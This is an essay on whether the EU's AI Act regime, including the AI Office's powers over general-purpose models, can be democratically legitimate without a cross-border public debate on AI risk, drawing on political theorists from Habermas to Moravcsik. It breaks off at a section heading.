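# Can EU AI governance be democratically legitimate without a shared public debate on AI risk?

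## The EU's AI rules and what democratic legitimacy means

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's law on artificial intelligence. It came into force in August 2024, applies in stages and binds companies and public bodies in all 27 member states. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to enforce it against companies that make general-purpose AI models, the large models behind products such as ChatGPT. The Commission can inspect a model, ask its provider to restrict or withdraw it, and impose fines. It acts for some 450 million people, who elect one European Parliament but follow the news in different languages and mostly through national media. If these people have never debated with one another what AI might do to them and how much risk to accept, can the Commission's decisions be democratically legitimate?

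On paper, the European Commission has considerable powers over general-purpose models. *Article 92*, in the Commission's online edition of the Act, allows the AI Office, the department that supervises these models, to evaluate a model to check whether the provider has followed the rules or to investigate a risk at EU level. It must first consult a board of national representatives. The Commission may demand access through an API, the interface through which other software uses the model, and even the source code. Under *Article 93*, it may then ask the provider to reduce a serious risk, limit sales or recall the model. If the provider offers commitments instead, the Commission can make them binding. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), published on the technology site The Next Web, puts the maximum fine at 3% of global turnover or €15 million. The location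 of the company's headquarters makes no difference.

### What the AI Act regulates

Most of the Act concerns AI systems, meaning finished applications such as a program that sorts job applications. The European Commission's online overview, *AI Act*, describes four levels of risk. The Act prohibits nine practices at the top level, including social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and the untargeted scraping of images to build facial recognition databases. High-risk uses, such as exam scoring, CV sorting, credit scoring and robot-assisted surgery, are legal but subject to strict requirements. Limited-risk systems must meet transparency requirements. A chatbot must tell users that they are dealing with a machine, and deepfakes need both a visible label and a machine-readable mark, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). Everything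 else, which is most AI, faces little or no regulation under the Act.

General-purpose models have their own rules because a single model can be built into thousands of applications its maker never planned. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, gives GPT-5, Gemini 3 and Mistral Large 3 as examples of these models. All providers must document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training material. Providers of models "with systemic risk", roughly the frontier models, must also evaluate them and act against dangers such as cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control.

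"AI risk" in the EU's rules therefore covers both biased programs that reject job applicants and models that their operators can no longer control. People in a country may argue at length about one of these risks and hardly mention the other.

The strictest duties apply to models that pose systemic risk. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model poses systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", and it is presumed to have them if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (additions and multiplications), or ten million billion billion. Because computing effort is only a rough measure of what a model can do, the Commission may also designate a model below this threshold if it judges the capabilities or impact equivalent. It may do so on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific advisers.

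The Commission must also revise the threshold when better algorithms or hardware make it out of date. It does so by delegated act, a rule that the Commission writes itself under authority from the legislators. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the AI Act, sets out the procedure. Parliament or the Council has three months to object to a new threshold, can extend this by another three, and can revoke the Commission's authority at any time. If neither objects, the threshold for the heaviest duties on companies changes without any vote in favour.

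The same Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules, so the dates of application now run as follows.

| Date | What begins to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight prohibitions |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of new general-purpose models; the rules on governance bodies |
| 2 August 2026 | Commission enforcement against model providers, including fines; transparency duties for chatbots and deepfakes |
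| 2 December 2026 | The ninth prohibition, on AI that generates non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material; machine-readable marks for generative systems already on the market before August 2026 |
| 2 August 2027 | Duties for general-purpose models already on the market before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for uses such as recruitment, education and credit |
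| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices |

### Who makes and enforces the rules

Eight kinds of institution share the work:

- The European Commission proposes EU laws, writes the detailed rules that the legislators delegate to it, and has sole power to enforce the duties of model providers.
- The European Parliament, which citizens elect directly, amends and adopts laws together with the Council.
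- The Council of the EU, in which ministers of the national governments sit, is the other half of the legislature.
- The AI Office does the Commission's daily work of supervising models, and also prepares guidelines and codes of practice.
- The AI Board has one representative per member state and one of them as its chair, under the European Commission's *Article 65*; it advises and coordinates.
- The Scientific Panel consists of 60 independent experts whom the European Commission recruited to warn the AI Office of systemic risks and advise on how to evaluate models.
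- The Advisory Forum gives technical advice from outside government; the European Commission chose its 174 members from more than 700 applicants in industry, civil society and academia.
- National authorities check AI systems on their own markets, where they can demand documents and impose fines, and appoint the bodies that assess high-risk systems before sale.

Citizens directly elect only one of these institutions, the European Parliament. They influence the Council indirectly, through national elections, and their indirect influence on the rest is weaker.

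The distance between voters and decisions also depends on the kind of AI. A German who suspects that recruitment software has treated her unfairly can, in principle, turn to a German authority that works in her language and answers to German politics. If she is worried about a frontier model, the authority is in Brussels. Marcelin contrasts this arrangement with the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law, which in principle leaves enforcement to national authorities, though they must cooperate on cross-border cases. Central enforcement has practical advantages, since 27 national regulators could hardly each build a laboratory for testing frontier models. The national system is also far from complete. Member states had to name their authorities by 2 August 2025, but in March 2026 the Commission's list of national contact points covered only eight member states.

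### Valid, accepted, and worth accepting

A law can be called legitimate in the sense that it is valid, meaning that the competent institutions adopted it by the correct procedure. Validity does not require public awareness of the law. The AI Act meets this test. The European Parliament endorsed the final text on 13 March 2024, the Council endorsed it on 21 May, and it was published in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette, on 12 July, according to europeansources.info. Parliament and the Council took the 2026 amendments through the same stages and published the result in all 24 official languages.

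Legitimacy can also mean that the people under an authority accept its right to give orders. Sociologists since Max Weber have studied this belief, and surveys can partly measure it. It helps a regulator, because people who accept its authority tend to comply even with decisions they dislike. But the belief can be mistaken, since citizens' trust in a regulator may not match how well it does its work.

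It takes argument, not a survey, to decide whether a rule deserves acceptance. The legal scholars Smuha and Yeung make such an argument in *The European Union's AI Act*. They take the Act's formal adoption as given, but object that many of its key provisions leave critical regulatory tasks largely to AI providers, without adequate oversight or effective means of redress. As a result, they argue, the Act may protect fundamental rights and democracy far less than its text suggests. If they are right, Europeans have less reason to accept the Act, however many of them approve of it.

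The dispute over public debate belongs mostly under this last heading, because a missing debate might weaken the claim that citizens *ought* to accept what the AI Office decides. A regulation passed without public debate is still law. The lack of debate need not damage belief in the regulator either, since people who have never heard of the AI Office have no particular reason to resent it.

### Input, output and throughput

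Scholars who examine that claim for the EU usually start from a distinction that the German political scientist Fritz Scharpf made familiar. Input legitimacy comes from citizens' influence on decisions (government by the people), and output legitimacy comes from decisions that serve citizens well (government for the people). Vivien Schmidt, a political scientist at Boston University, thought this left out what happens inside the institutions. In *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, she added throughput legitimacy, which depends on how effective, accountable, transparent, inclusive and open to consultation the governing process is.

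Parliament's negotiating position of June 2023 may be an example of input legitimacy in the making of the AI Act. Smuha and Yeung recount that the elected members wanted remedies for people affected by AI systems and mandatory assessments of the impact on fundamental rights. The strength of this example depends on whether the members were acting on their voters' wishes, which is hard to show. Europeans had elected that Parliament in 2019, two years before the Commission proposed the Act and three before ChatGPT appeared.

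Output legitimacy depends on whether governance produces good results for citizens. If the AI Office finds that a new model could help an amateur attack a power grid, and the provider fixes the fault before anyone exploits it, citizens are better off even if no newspaper reports the case. This argument is attractive for frontier models, where the technical questions are difficult and a mistake could do serious harm. But it also depends on the office's ability to deliver. In the week before the office's powers took effect, Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counted 36 staff in the unit that evaluates models. A small unit can do good work, particularly if it hires outside experts, but anyone who defends the Act's legitimacy on these grounds has to show what the office has achieved.

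The Advisory Forum is an example of throughput legitimacy. The European Commission's *Article 67* requires the forum to balance commercial and non-commercial interests in its membership and to publish a report every year. The Act's governance chapter has applied since 2 August 2025, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 113*, but the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency, a permanent member, dates the forum's first meeting to 19 June 2026. The rules for model providers therefore applied for more than ten months before the body meant to bring in outside views had met. In Statewatch's *Joint letter to challenge the delay and limited transparency*, Access Now, Amnesty International, the consumer organisation BEUC and many other groups objected to how the Commission was setting up the forum. Their objection is about procedure, so it would stand even if every rule that emerged in the meantime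 were a good one.

The democratic legitimacy of EU AI governance depends heavily on whether one kind of legitimacy can make up for a shortage of another. Schmidt (2010) observed in the working paper *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited* that scholars had mostly analysed the EU in terms of trade-offs between effective policy and citizen participation. If such trade-offs are acceptable, an AI Office that prevents disasters can be legitimate with little public involvement. In a later chapter, *Is There a Deficit of Throughput Legitimacy in the EU?*, Schmidt (2019) argues that good procedure, or throughput, is indispensable but no substitute for input or output. An AI Office that consulted everyone and published everything would still need to show that citizens had some influence on its decisions and that the decisions served them.

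### Support, attention and debate

Support, attention and debate are different things, though discussions of "what Europeans think about AI rules" tend to mix them up. Support is an opinion, which a person expresses by saying yes when asked whether the EU should regulate AI. Attention, which researchers call salience, is how much AI matters to that person compared with issues such as rents, wars or hospitals, and whether she follows news about it. Debate is an exchange in which people hear others' reasons and have to answer them.

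Public support for regulation, attention to AI and a shared European debate can each exist without the others. Someone may tell a pollster they favour strict rules and then not think about AI again for a year. A deepfake scandal may fill front pages in every member state in the same week without Finnish readers learning what Italians want to do about it. Attention is then high everywhere, but each of the 27 countries is having its own debate. And a fierce debate may leave people less united in support of regulation than before.

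Support, attention and debate also bear on legitimacy in different ways. Support is some evidence that people believe the EU has a right to act, though only in general terms. Someone who agrees that AI needs rules has expressed no view on a threshold of 10^25 operations, or on whether the Commission should be able to recall a model. Attention matters for accountability, because voters can punish only what they notice. Of the three, only debate can bring out conflicts between groups and countries and make people reconsider. If the Commission withdrew a frontier model, the gain in safety would be spread across the EU, but the loss would fall hardest on the firms and hospitals that relied on it, and these might be concentrated in a few member states. The Commission could not learn how Europeans weigh that gain against that loss from a poll on whether AI needs regulation, and most respondents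 would never have had to consider the trade-off.

Well before the AI Act, Schmidt (2003) argued in *The European Union*, a paper on the EU as a "regional state", that the real sources of the EU's democratic deficit were a lack of politics and a lack of discourse. If the same diagnosis holds for AI, even very high support for regulation in surveys would leave the deficit in place, because survey respondents don't debate the issue with one another.

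## Whether legitimate rule needs a shared public debate

Schmidt's claim that the EU has too little politics and too little discourse counts against the AI Act only if legitimate rule needs that discourse. Many political theorists believe it does. Others, including two of the best-known scholars of the EU, think this demand comes from an idealised picture of democracy that no country lives up to. In their view, the EU can legitimately regulate many things that its citizens never discuss.

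The case for debate comes from deliberative democracy, a family of theories in which votes alone do not make a decision legitimate, because citizens must also be able to hear the reasons for it and answer them. Applied to AI, the argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. A binding rule is legitimate only if its makers can justify it to the people it binds.
2. They can justify it only through a public exchange of reasons that those people can follow and join.
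3. An EU rule binds people in 27 countries, so the exchange has to cross national borders.
4. On AI risk, Europeans have no such exchange.
5. The EU's rules on AI risk therefore lack democratic legitimacy.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so critics must reject a premise. Premise 4 is a factual claim about media and politics, and it could be true of catastrophic risk from frontier models but false of facial recognition. The theorists mostly disagree about premises 2 and 3. The argument also has a milder version, in which the lack of a debate makes a rule less legitimate but not illegitimate, since legitimacy comes in degrees.

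### Reasons, and the right to answer them

Premise 1 has the widest support. In *Does the EU Suffer from a Democratic Deficit?*, Lord (2008) lists a right to justification among five conditions of democracy. He cites John Stuart Mill, who wanted people on the losing side to feel that others had heard their opinion and set it aside for "what are thought to be superior reasons". Suppose the Commission restricts an AI model, and a hospital in Portugal loses the diagnostic tool that depends on it. The Commission owes the hospital an explanation, though the hospital need not agree with the decision.

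A regulator could meet that demand with very little debate, by publishing a well-argued statement of reasons, even if nobody read it. Premise 2 adds that the reasons have to survive public criticism. Its best-known defender is the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who argued that a law is valid only if everyone it affects could agree to it in a rational discussion. Nobody can observe what people *could* agree to, so a real public has to test the reasons. Kraus (2005), following Habermas, describes the public sphere as the structures between citizens and institutions that confer legitimacy by exposing decisions to citizens' "critical examination and judgment". Newspapers, associations and parties bring problems from ordinary life to parliament, then bring parliament's decisions back to citizens for criticism.

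Habermas accepts that courts and ministries work by routine most of the time, without public discussion, as long as citizens can interrupt the routine when a conflict matters to them. By this standard, EU AI governance can be legitimate even if most Europeans have never heard of the AI Office's test procedures. Its legitimacy would be in doubt if a serious conflict over AI arose and people had no way to force it onto the agenda in Brussels.

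In *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020), the philosopher Cristina Lafont applies this line of thought to experts by separating ordinary deference from blind deference. A patient who follows a doctor's advice defers, but she can ask questions, get a second opinion or leave. She would defer blindly if she had to do whatever the doctor decided and could not check or challenge it. Lafont objects that citizens who must defer blindly cannot regard the laws as their own. She also argues that although a well-informed body may find a better policy than the public would, the public has to live by it, and people whose beliefs have not changed may resist it or vote to reverse it.

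This leaves room for an AI Office. Citizens can let the Scientific Panel estimate what a model can do, as long as courts, journalists and opposition politicians can challenge the estimate and get an answer. Premise 2 then requires only that debate always be possible, which is easier to defend than requiring that everyone has already debated. But if no party disagrees with the Commission about frontier models, no newspaper assigns a reporter to cover them, and the documents are written in technical English that few voters read, citizens are deferring blindly, whatever their legal rights.

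### Grimm and Habermas on a European public

Premise 3 was central to a dispute in 1995. Dieter Grimm, then a judge on Germany's Federal Constitutional Court, argued in an article that Europe did not need a constitution. He wrote that a parliament makes a system democratic only if parties, associations and media connect it with citizens between elections. In Europe these were almost all national. Grimm saw language as the largest obstacle to Europe-wide ones, because most Europeans could not follow or join a debate in another language. He concluded that giving the European Parliament more power would not make Europe more democratic, and would move decisions away from the national publics that could still discuss them.

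In *The State "über alles"*, Weiler (1995) discussed the "no demos thesis", the claim that Europe has no people of its own (a demos is a people that can govern itself). *The Integrative Function of a European Constitution* places Grimm among those for whom a constitution presupposes a state and a people. Grimm asked for enough sense of belonging together to make people accept majority decisions and share burdens, and for the ability to discuss common problems. He did not ask for common descent, so the label can mislead. In *Integration durch Verfassung*, Grimm (2004) still saw no legal need to turn the EU treaties into a constitution, since they already allowed every necessary or desirable reform.

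In his 1995 reply, Habermas conceded most of the diagnosis. But according to Hwang's summary of the exchange in *Konstitutionalisierung jenseits der Demokratie?*, he thought Europe could have a democracy and a constitution without a people that existed before politics. Nations had to be formed too. Newspapers, schools and mass parties had helped turn Bavarians and Saxons into Germans, and common institutions might do something similar for Europeans, with English as a second language. In *Why Europe Needs a Constitution*, Habermas later described the task as conserving the democratic achievements of the nation-state "beyond its own limits". According to the abstract of a Spanish version, *¿Por qué necesita Europa una Constitución?* (Habermas, 2013), a constitutional debate that begins with a referendum could "seize the imagination of Europeans". Habermas pictured national debates opening up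 to one another, with each reporting and translating the others' arguments, rather than a single audience reading a single European newspaper.

Grimm's and Habermas's positions have opposite implications for AI governance. If Grimm is right, powers over AI models should stay with the member states, where the public debates take place. This is a problem for frontier models, because a country can keep a product out of its shops, but a cyberattack that uses a model its neighbour tolerates can still reach its power grid. If Habermas is right, EU rules may come before a European public and help to create it, so the lack of a debate in 2024 would not make the AI Act permanently illegitimate. But this defence requires the debate to develop eventually. More than thirty years after the exchange, anyone who defends an EU decision on Habermas's grounds should be able to name a cross-border debate that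 earlier decisions produced.

### Majone and rules without losers

The Italian political scientist Giandomenico Majone rejects premise 2 for a large class of decisions. Follesdal and Hix set out his reasoning, then criticise it, in *Why there is a Democratic Deficit in the EU*. Majone sees the EU as essentially a regulator, much like a telecoms agency or a central bank. Regulation corrects market failures, and ideally it makes some people better off and nobody worse off (a Pareto improvement). He argues that elected majorities would shape such rules to suit their short-term wishes, at the expense of minorities and of their own long-term interests, so governments do well to hand regulation to independent bodies. These bodies earn acceptance through expertise, transparency, court review and outside scrutiny. In his view, the EU's real problem is a lack of credibility.

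Majone (2006), in *Reaction of Giandomenico Majone to Andrew Moravcsik's article*, accepts that deliberation helps when the problem is to find an efficient solution. But he argues that participation and debate become "even counterproductive" when the issue is who gets what, and cites the endless discussions about the Common Agricultural Policy. Deliberative democrats most want public debate in these cases, where interests conflict.

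Follesdal and Hix agree with Majone that independent experts may decide policies that have no losers, but they think this covers far fewer policies than he supposes. They place policies on a continuum. At one end are court rulings on property rights and technical standards for consumer products, which have few correct answers. Interest rates and competition policy come next. Most EU market regulation lies further along and has identifiable losers, such as firms that lose a protected home market or factories that must cut emissions. Spending programmes are at the far end. Majone's argument gives no reason to shield policies with losers from political contest.

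The AI Act is market regulation, so on this continuum it probably has losers. That makes Majone's theory an awkward defence of the AI Office, because the theory does not entitle an independent EU body to make decisions about AI that redistribute risk or money. It implies that national majorities should make those decisions, and Follesdal and Hix point out that applying it consistently would require the EU to return many of its powers.

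### Moravcsik on national checks and low salience

Andrew Moravcsik, an American political scientist, defends the EU without assuming that its policies have no losers. In *In Defence of the 'Democratic Deficit'*, Moravcsik (2002) argues that critics compare the EU with an ideal parliamentary democracy when they should compare it with real ones, which delegate a great deal to courts, central banks and agencies. He argues that the EU does well by that standard. Ministers in the Council act on instructions from governments that voters can remove, and the directly elected Parliament must also agree. When Moravcsik wrote, an ordinary directive needed between 74 and 100 per cent of the weighted votes in the Council, more than any national parliament requires for a law. On this view, citizens control the EU through their national politics, so their national debates do not have to merge.

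Moravcsik also gives three reasons for insulating some bodies from voters. Few people have the time to study how a drug authority works, so specialists save everyone effort and usually know more. Courts protect minorities from majorities. And an insulated body can sometimes serve the majority better than open politics, which small groups with a strong interest in the outcome often capture. The EU may then be "more 'representative'" because it is less democratic in a narrow sense.

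Moravcsik then notes that the top five issues for voters in most West European democracies at the time were health care, education, law and order, pensions and social security, and taxation, and that none was primarily the EU's responsibility. The EU dealt with trade, technical regulation and other matters that few people think about when they vote. Moravcsik concludes that citizens stay out of EU politics more from lack of interest than from lack of opportunity. This is an objection to premise 2 as much as premise 3. Hardly anyone has debated how aircraft inspectors certify an engine, at home or across borders, yet few people call the certificates undemocratic.

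The defence fits some parts of the AI Act better than others. Ministers and members of the European Parliament adopted the Act much as Moravcsik describes, and national authorities will apply most of the rules for high-risk systems. But his defence in 2002 relied partly on the EU implementing "very few of its own regulations", with monetary and competition policy among the exceptions. General-purpose models are now another exception. The Commission supervises them itself and can change the computing threshold without a vote in favour from Parliament or the Council. National voters are further removed from these decisions than from those in most of the policy areas Moravcsik was defending. The best precedent is competition policy, where the Commission has long ruled on mergers that few Europeans discussed.

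### Where low salience comes from

Follesdal and Hix's reply threatens the whole argument from low interest, because the lack of debate may have caused the lack of interest. They write that how much people care about an issue is "endogenous to the political process", meaning that politics itself helps to produce it. If no party takes a position on the EU's AI rules, rivals have nothing to contradict, journalists have no conflict to report and voters see no choice to make. Pollsters then find that the subject ranks low, and defenders of delegation cite the finding as proof that nobody wants a debate.

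People often work out what they want from a policy by listening to parties argue about it, so a policy that matches today's opinions may not match the opinions people would hold after hearing the argument. Follesdal and Hix add that a good match isn't enough without a way to maintain it. A benevolent ruler's subjects may get just what they want, but they can't make sure that the ruler stays benevolent or that the next one will be. Elections with real alternatives give people a way to do this, but the EU has never quite had them. National parties fight European elections largely on the record of national governments.

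Culpepper and Fung (2006) attribute much of the failure to national politics. They argue that in many member states, the main parties of left and right no longer compete over deregulation that national governments decide together but that often appears to come from Brussels. Something similar could happen with AI. If every large party in a country wants investment in AI and none wants to discuss its dangers, voters worried about frontier models have no large party to vote for, and a survey of party positions would show a consensus despite their concern.

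*What Can We Learn from the Collapse of the European Constitutional Project?* (Moravcsik, 2006) gives the best answer to Follesdal and Hix, although it does not mention them. The draft EU constitution was, in effect, a test of whether politicians can create a debate by offering one. European leaders set up a convention of about 200 members, partly to involve the public, and it deliberated for 18 months. Few citizens were aware of it, and few could say afterwards what the document contained. When France and the Netherlands held referendums in 2005, people argued about immigration from outside Europe, welfare reform, globalisation and the exchange rate at which the Dutch had entered the euro. The Irish vote on the Lisbon Treaty in 2008 was similar. In the forum to which Lord contributed, Moravcsik reports that 42% of "no" voters told pollsters they had opposed the treaty because they did not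 know its content.

Moravcsik's explanation is that following a new issue takes time and displaces something a person already cares about, so people do it only if they have a stake in the outcome. In his view, a debate that politicians force on them fills up with national grievances and symbols. He can accept that politics affects salience while denying that politicians can raise it at will when an issue has little bearing on people's lives.

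The constitution was an imperfect test, however. Moravcsik describes it as a document of modest changes that gave the EU almost no new powers. Even if people won't debate a text like that, they might still debate one that changes a lot. Follesdal and Hix, moreover, consider referendums a poor way to argue about everyday policy, and propose instead a contest between candidates for Commission president with rival programmes. Culpepper and Fung, in *Do All Bridges Collapse?*, also think Moravcsik generalises too far, because empirical social science "has not spoken decisively" on whether new forms of participation would help. European parties did name lead candidates for the Commission presidency in 2014, and turnout barely changed from 2009. This gives Moravcsik some support, although turnout is weak evidence of whether people argued.

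On AI, the disagreement depends on whether people have a stake. Moravcsik names the political scientist Philippe Schmitter as one of the few to confront the problem of giving Europeans one. Schmitter proposed replacing farm and regional subsidies with a guaranteed income for the poorest third of Europeans, which Moravcsik judged infeasible. AI could create a stake without such a scheme, by taking jobs or causing a serious accident. If it does, parties will be able to win votes by disagreeing about AI, and the argument from low salience will lose its main premise.

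### Results, procedure and several peoples

Scharpf's output legitimacy is another way around premise 2, since an institution can gain legitimacy by solving shared problems, even without a public debate. But Scharpf argues that people will make large sacrifices for one another only if they feel they belong to the same community, and Europeans feel this mainly about their own countries. Results can therefore justify the EU's handling of shared problems much more easily than its handling of conflicts over who must make sacrifices.

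Frontier models pose a further difficulty because the public may be unable to see the results of regulating them. Suppose bad regulation leaves a 1% chance of an AI catastrophe every year. Europeans would still have about a 90% chance of getting through ten years without one, and they might credit the regulator for what was only luck. The AI Office can show that it found and fixed particular faults, but it can't easily show that it has made catastrophe unlikely.

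Good results may also fail to win acceptance. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, gives the example of social media platforms, which gave far more people the means to speak and organise, yet the public still asked why a few companies should set the rules. Abiri is writing about whether people believe that power is rightful, so the example does not refute Scharpf, who writes about what makes power deserve acceptance. For the same reason, Moravcsik's evidence about trust does not refute deliberative democrats. Fishkin (2006), in *A reaction for Notre Europe to Andrew Moravcsik's article*, notes that Moravcsik doubts both that participation leads to informed deliberation and that informed decisions lead to trust. Moravcsik supports the second doubt with surveys in which Europeans trust armies and courts more than political parties. These surveys are a good reason not to promise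 the AI Office that more debate will bring it more trust, but they do not settle whether the office owes citizens a debate.

Schmidt's throughput legitimacy retains part of premise 2, because it requires officials to give reasons and listen to outsiders even when the wider public is not paying attention. But most people who answer consultations have a professional reason to, which supports Schmidt's own view that procedure cannot replace citizens' influence.

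Supporters of "demoi-cracy" focus on premise 3. The word comes from *demoi*, the plural of *demos*, and the political scientist Kalypso Nicolaïdis has done most to develop the idea. On this view, the EU's peoples govern together without becoming one people, so they need no single public. Each can debate AI in its own language and media, but the debates have to be open to one another. A French debate about building a national AI champion would fall short if nobody in it considered what a badly secured French model might do to Estonia. This standard is more demanding than Moravcsik's, because national debates on AI must exist and must take the neighbours into account. It is close to what Habermas came to mean by a European public, although supporters of demoi-cracy do not expect the peoples to grow into one.

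### A test method and a level of risk

The theories are easier to compare on particular decisions. Suppose the AI Office needs a method for testing whether a model would help an amateur break into a company's network. Officials have to choose the simulated network, the number of attempts, the time limit, the tools, and whether to leave the model's safety filters on. The test is meant to predict what would happen outside the laboratory, so some choices are plainly better than others, and experts can show one another that a method predicts badly. Almost everyone gains from a more accurate test, including providers with safe models.

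Delegating this decision is easy to defend, and a debate in 24 languages about the time limit would add little. The decision belongs near the end of the continuum where Follesdal and Hix themselves put technical standards, and it is the kind of work Moravcsik would leave to specialists. Lafont's objection does not apply if independent researchers can repeat the test and publish any disagreement.

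Still, a technical document can conceal a political choice, such as whether a model that breaks in on three attempts out of a hundred has failed. A stricter pass mark will keep more dangerous models off the market, but also more harmless ones. Measuring what a model can do is work for experts, but the pass mark depends on how much danger people are willing to accept. Unver argues in *From Technocracy to Democracy* that under the AI Act, expert-driven processes largely settle questions such as what level of risk is acceptable and which trade-offs to make in fairness. For example, industry and technical experts dominate the bodies that write the technical standards for high-risk systems, and a provider that follows those standards is presumed to comply with the law.

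That is the other decision, and delegating it is much harder to justify. Suppose a new model would add €50 billion a year to the European economy but carry a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of enabling an attack that kills 100,000 people. The expected toll is ten deaths a year, compared with roughly 20,000 on the EU's roads. Someone who counts only expected deaths would probably allow the model. Someone else may give extra weight to disasters that kill many people at once, ask who receives the €50 billion, or object that the people at risk never agreed to it. None of them has made a technical mistake. In practice, experts would also disagree about the probability, perhaps by a factor of a hundred, and someone would have to decide who bears the burden of proof.

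Majone's theory gives the AI Office no authority over this choice, because some people would lose from it. Scharpf's theory supports that authority only slightly more, since Europeans share an interest in avoiding catastrophe but not in making any particular sacrifice to avoid it. Moravcsik's argument supports it better. AI companies are a small group with much to gain, while the benefit of avoiding a catastrophe is spread thinly over everyone. In such cases, an insulated body may represent the majority better than parliament does. The argument deserves to be taken seriously, particularly if governments are competing for AI investment. But Follesdal and Hix warn that independent regulators are prone to capture, because the companies they regulate lobby them heavily.

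The argument for insulation also has a gap. Moravcsik says that most insulated institutions exist to carry out earlier bargains impartially. A central bank can resist pressure for low interest rates because politicians first agreed that they wanted stable prices. An AI Office could resist pressure from companies and governments in the same way if politicians had first agreed how much catastrophic risk to accept. If they haven't, the office has no bargain to carry out and must itself decide how much risk to accept on behalf of 450 million people.

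So premise 2 is much more plausible for the level of risk than for the test method. Premise 3 is also more plausible here, because the countries share the choice. Poles cannot have a lower risk of catastrophe than Danes from the same model on the same market. If each country settles on its own figure without hearing why the others chose theirs, ministers will bring 27 figures to Brussels and have to agree on one somewhere in between. Moravcsik would accept that compromise as legitimate, and it would be legitimate under demoi-cracy if people in each country had taken the other countries' debates seriously. It is less clear that Europeans need anything closer to a single debate, and the example does not prove that they do.

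### When a crisis comes, or the technology moves

Moravcsik mentions in a footnote how the EU dealt with mad cow disease. Some bureaucracies were captured, a crisis followed, and reforms then gave more weight to the public interest, as they would have in any Western democracy. A crisis can draw public attention to a technical subject, so a debate that nobody wanted earlier can still lead to reform. This is reassuring for harms that a society can survive and learn from, but much less so for a catastrophe, where the first crisis may do the damage that the debate was supposed to prevent.

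An emergency is also a poor time to begin a public debate. If a model is helping attackers to shut down hospitals, the Commission may have to act within days, and few deliberative democrats would ask it to wait for 27 national debates. They could accept the Commission restricting the model first and giving its reasons afterwards. The Commission can lift a restriction next month if the public debate goes against it. But if it allows a company to release a dangerous model for public download, the copies cannot be recalled, whatever a later debate concludes. Delegated power is therefore easier to defend when officials use it to delay something than when they use it to permit something irreversible.

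Rapid progress in AI weakens delegation in a less dramatic way. Politicians handed over their powers with certain models in mind, and as models change, that mandate goes out of date. Follesdal and Hix point out that without electoral competition, EU institutions have little incentive to revise a policy when citizens' preferences shift. For example, the Commission might raise the computing threshold because better hardware has made 10^25 operations common among harmless models, which would be a technical correction. It might also raise the threshold to relieve European companies of costly duties, which would mean accepting more risk for economic gain. The legal procedure is the same in both cases, and outsiders may find it hard to tell them apart.

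The speed of the technology is also the best practical argument for delegation. The EU took about three years to turn the proposed AI Act into law, and no legislature working at that pace could approve every new test. The EU could respect both points by leaving tests and measurements to the AI Office and having elected politicians decide at fixed intervals how much risk is acceptable. Majone and Moravcsik could both accept this. Deliberative democrats would still want to know whether anyone outside the institutions had taken part in the debate.

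The theories require different things of EU rules on AI, so different evidence would count against the rules under each of them.

| Theory | What it requires | Evidence that would show failure |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberative democracy across borders | Citizens in different countries can hear and answer one another's reasons, and can force a major conflict onto the EU's agenda | National debates on AI risk ignore one another, or a major conflict never reaches the EU institutions |
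| National publics first | Decisions stay where parties, media and a common language support a debate | Major choices about AI risk move to Brussels, and no comparable debate follows them |
| No blind deference to experts | Citizens can check and challenge expert decisions and get an answer | Courts, journalists and opposition parties cannot obtain the AI Office's reasons or reopen its decisions |
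| Independent regulators | Experts decide only matters with few or no losers, under outside scrutiny | The AI Office decides who gains and who bears the risk, or model providers capture it |
| National checks and low salience | Elected governments and the European Parliament keep control, and the EU delegates only what national democracies also delegate | Neither can correct the Commission, or voters come to care strongly about AI and still have no influence |
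| Political contest | Parties offer rival policies on AI, and voters can remove those responsible | Parties offer no alternatives, or elections make no difference to EU policy on AI |
| Good results | The rules solve problems that Europeans share, without heavy sacrifices by particular groups | Serious harm occurs that the EU could have prevented, or some groups bear large costs for the benefit of others |
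| Good procedure | Officials work openly, give reasons and hear all affected interests | Officials keep no usable records, meet companies in private or consult only after deciding |
| Demoi-cracy | Each people debates AI for itself and considers the effects on the others | Some countries have no debate, or national debates disregard the risks they create for their neighbours |

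## How far national media in Europe form one debate

Whether Europeans share a public debate about AI risk depends partly on newspapers and broadcasters, because most people hear of a decision in Brussels or an objection from Madrid only if their own country's media report it. Since the 1990s, researchers have measured how often this happens, mostly on subjects such as the euro, farming and immigration. Their findings roughly indicate how much cross-border debate the EU normally produces, and so how much we could expect on AI.

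### One public sphere or several linked ones

A European public sphere could consist of newspapers and channels that people in every member state follow. Attempts to create such media have mostly failed. In *Who inhabits the European public sphere?*, the sociologist Ruud Koopmans (2007) notes that the newspaper *The European* quickly disappeared, while the television station Euronews and the weekly *European Voice* reached only small audiences. The *Financial Times* and the *International Herald Tribune* did find readers across borders, but as global rather than European newspapers. If a shared debate required common European media, the EU would have hardly any shared debates.

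Most researchers therefore look for links between national public spheres, and call the growth of these links Europeanisation. Vertical Europeanisation connects a country with the EU institutions, for example when a Dutch newspaper quotes a commissioner or a Dutch union demands a new EU rule. Horizontal Europeanisation connects countries with one another. *The Transformation of Political Mobilisation and Communication in European Public Spheres* (European Commission, 2005), the final report of a project Koopmans led on both forms, distinguishes weak from strong horizontal Europeanisation. In the weak form, the media report on a debate in another country, as when a Danish newspaper covers an Italian row about AI in schools. In the strong form, people address one another across the border, as when a Danish minister publicly answers an Italian minister.

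Vertical links help people hold EU institutions to account. That may be enough for Moravcsik, who thinks voters control the EU through national politics. Habermas and the supporters of demoi-cracy also require horizontal links, because Danes cannot consider Italians' reasons if they never hear them.

### Four conditions for a shared debate

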